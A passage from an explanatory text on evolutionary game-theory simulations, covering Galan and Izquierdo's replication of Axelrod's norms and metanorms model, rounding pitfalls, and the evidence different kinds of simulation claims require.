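Most of this evidence against Axelrod comes from other simulations. The folk theorem identifies the possible equilibria but not which one a population will reach, and Binmore credits Axelrod with making evolution the standard way to study that question. *Twenty Years on* (Hoffmann, 2000) similarly concludes that Axelrod's results depend partly on the parameters, but that the work provided a general framework and new methods for studying players who learn and are not fully rational. Binmore's complaint therefore applies most strongly to simulation without theory. Researchers can use theory to work out which equilibria to expect and which assumptions to vary.

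### Checking the program: Axelrod's norms model

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms to check whether the program worked as described and whether Axelrod had run it long enough. These questions are separate from whether the model resembles the world.

The model has 20 players. Each has a *boldness* and a *vengefulness* between 0 and 1, in steps of 1/7. In every round, each player gets one chance to defect. A player who defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. The program draws a random probability s that any given other player will see the defection, and the potential defector defects if its boldness is greater than s. Those who see a defection punish it with a probability equal to their vengefulness. When a player punishes a defector, the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. After four rounds,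 players who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one below leave none, and the rest leave one. Mutation then flips each of the six bits that encode a player with probability 0.01.

Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff, so Axelrod expected the norm against defection to collapse. In a second version, players can also punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it, a rule Axelrod called a *metanorm*. He ran each version five times, for 100 generations each. The norm became established in all five runs with metanorms, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

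Galan and Izquierdo ran each version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm collapses without metanorms. With metanorms, it was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Starting conditions make no difference in the long run, because mutation can take the population from any state to any other. They then changed one assumption at a time in the version with metanorms:

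| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | collapses much sooner and stays collapsed more reliably |
| Cost and penalty for punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | collapses quickly |
| Defection earns 10 instead of 3 | established in almost all runs |
| Pick two players at random and copy the one with the higher score | collapses quickly, and almost always in the long run |

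A short calculation explains the strange third row. Suppose everyone always punishes. A player who defects gains 3 points and every other player loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead. On average, the 19 punishers then take 171s points from the defector and lose 2s each, so the defector falls back by 169s relative to each of them. The defector comes out ahead only if s is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. Because boldness comes in steps of 1/7, the best available value is zero, and defections almost stop. Players who would punish then score the same as those who would not, so vengefulness drifts. If it drifts low enough, bold players can spread. Defectors return to a tit-for-tat population in the same way, after always cooperate has drifted in.

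When defection earns 10, the threshold rises to 11/169, and a boldness of 1/7 is only slightly worse than zero. Some players therefore keep defecting, players who don't punish them keep getting caught, and vengefulness stays high. A lower mutation rate has the opposite effect, because vengefulness then has more time to drift between defections.

Galan and Izquierdo's version also depends on a detail that Axelrod left unclear. If everyone has the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the copying rule is ambiguous. Galan and Izquierdo give every player two copies and then delete half of the copies at random, which causes drift exactly when nobody is defecting. Giving every player one copy would avoid this drift. They warn that a different choice here can change the long-run results significantly. The collapse is therefore better evidence that Axelrod's conclusion was fragile than that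 metanorms fail.

Rounding can also change results. Binmore and two colleagues ran half a million simulations of the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. They had to use fifteen decimal places because ten were too few. Even simple sums can go wrong, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 three times gives slightly more than 0.3. Under copy-the-best, an error this small can turn a tie into a win. Whole-number payoffs avoid the problem in many models.

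Galan and Izquierdo published their source code, so others can see how they handled the ambiguous case. Published code often settles questions that a verbal description leaves open, as it did in the 2025 reconstruction of Axelrod's second tournament. But rerunning code repeats its mistakes, and writing a new program from the description, as Galan and Izquierdo did, is a better way to find them.

### Five kinds of claim

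Evidence that is good enough for one claim about a simulation may be far too weak for another. These claims run roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest, with examples from the ten-round game:

| Claim | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: the outcome can occur under these rules | Defectors can return to a population of tit-for-tat players | One run of a correct program, with every rule stated |
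| Sensitivity: the outcome depends on a certain assumption | A small cost of playing tit-for-tat makes always defect the most common strategy | Runs or calculations that differ only in that assumption, with enough runs to rule out chance |
| Mechanism: a certain process produces the outcome | Defectors return because always cooperate drifts in first | The outcome disappears without the process and survives changes to other assumptions. To show that the process operates in a real population, someone must also observe its steps there |
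| Long-run frequency: the population spends a certain share of time in a state | A population of 50 spends 78% of its time at tit-for-tat | An exact calculation, or several independent runs that each include many moves between states, along with the mutation rate, the supply of mutants and the selection intensity |
| Prediction: a real population will behave this way | Members of a certain group will mostly cooperate next year | Measurements of that group's payoffs, contacts and ways of changing strategy, and a forecast made in advance that beats a simple guess such as "the same as last year" |
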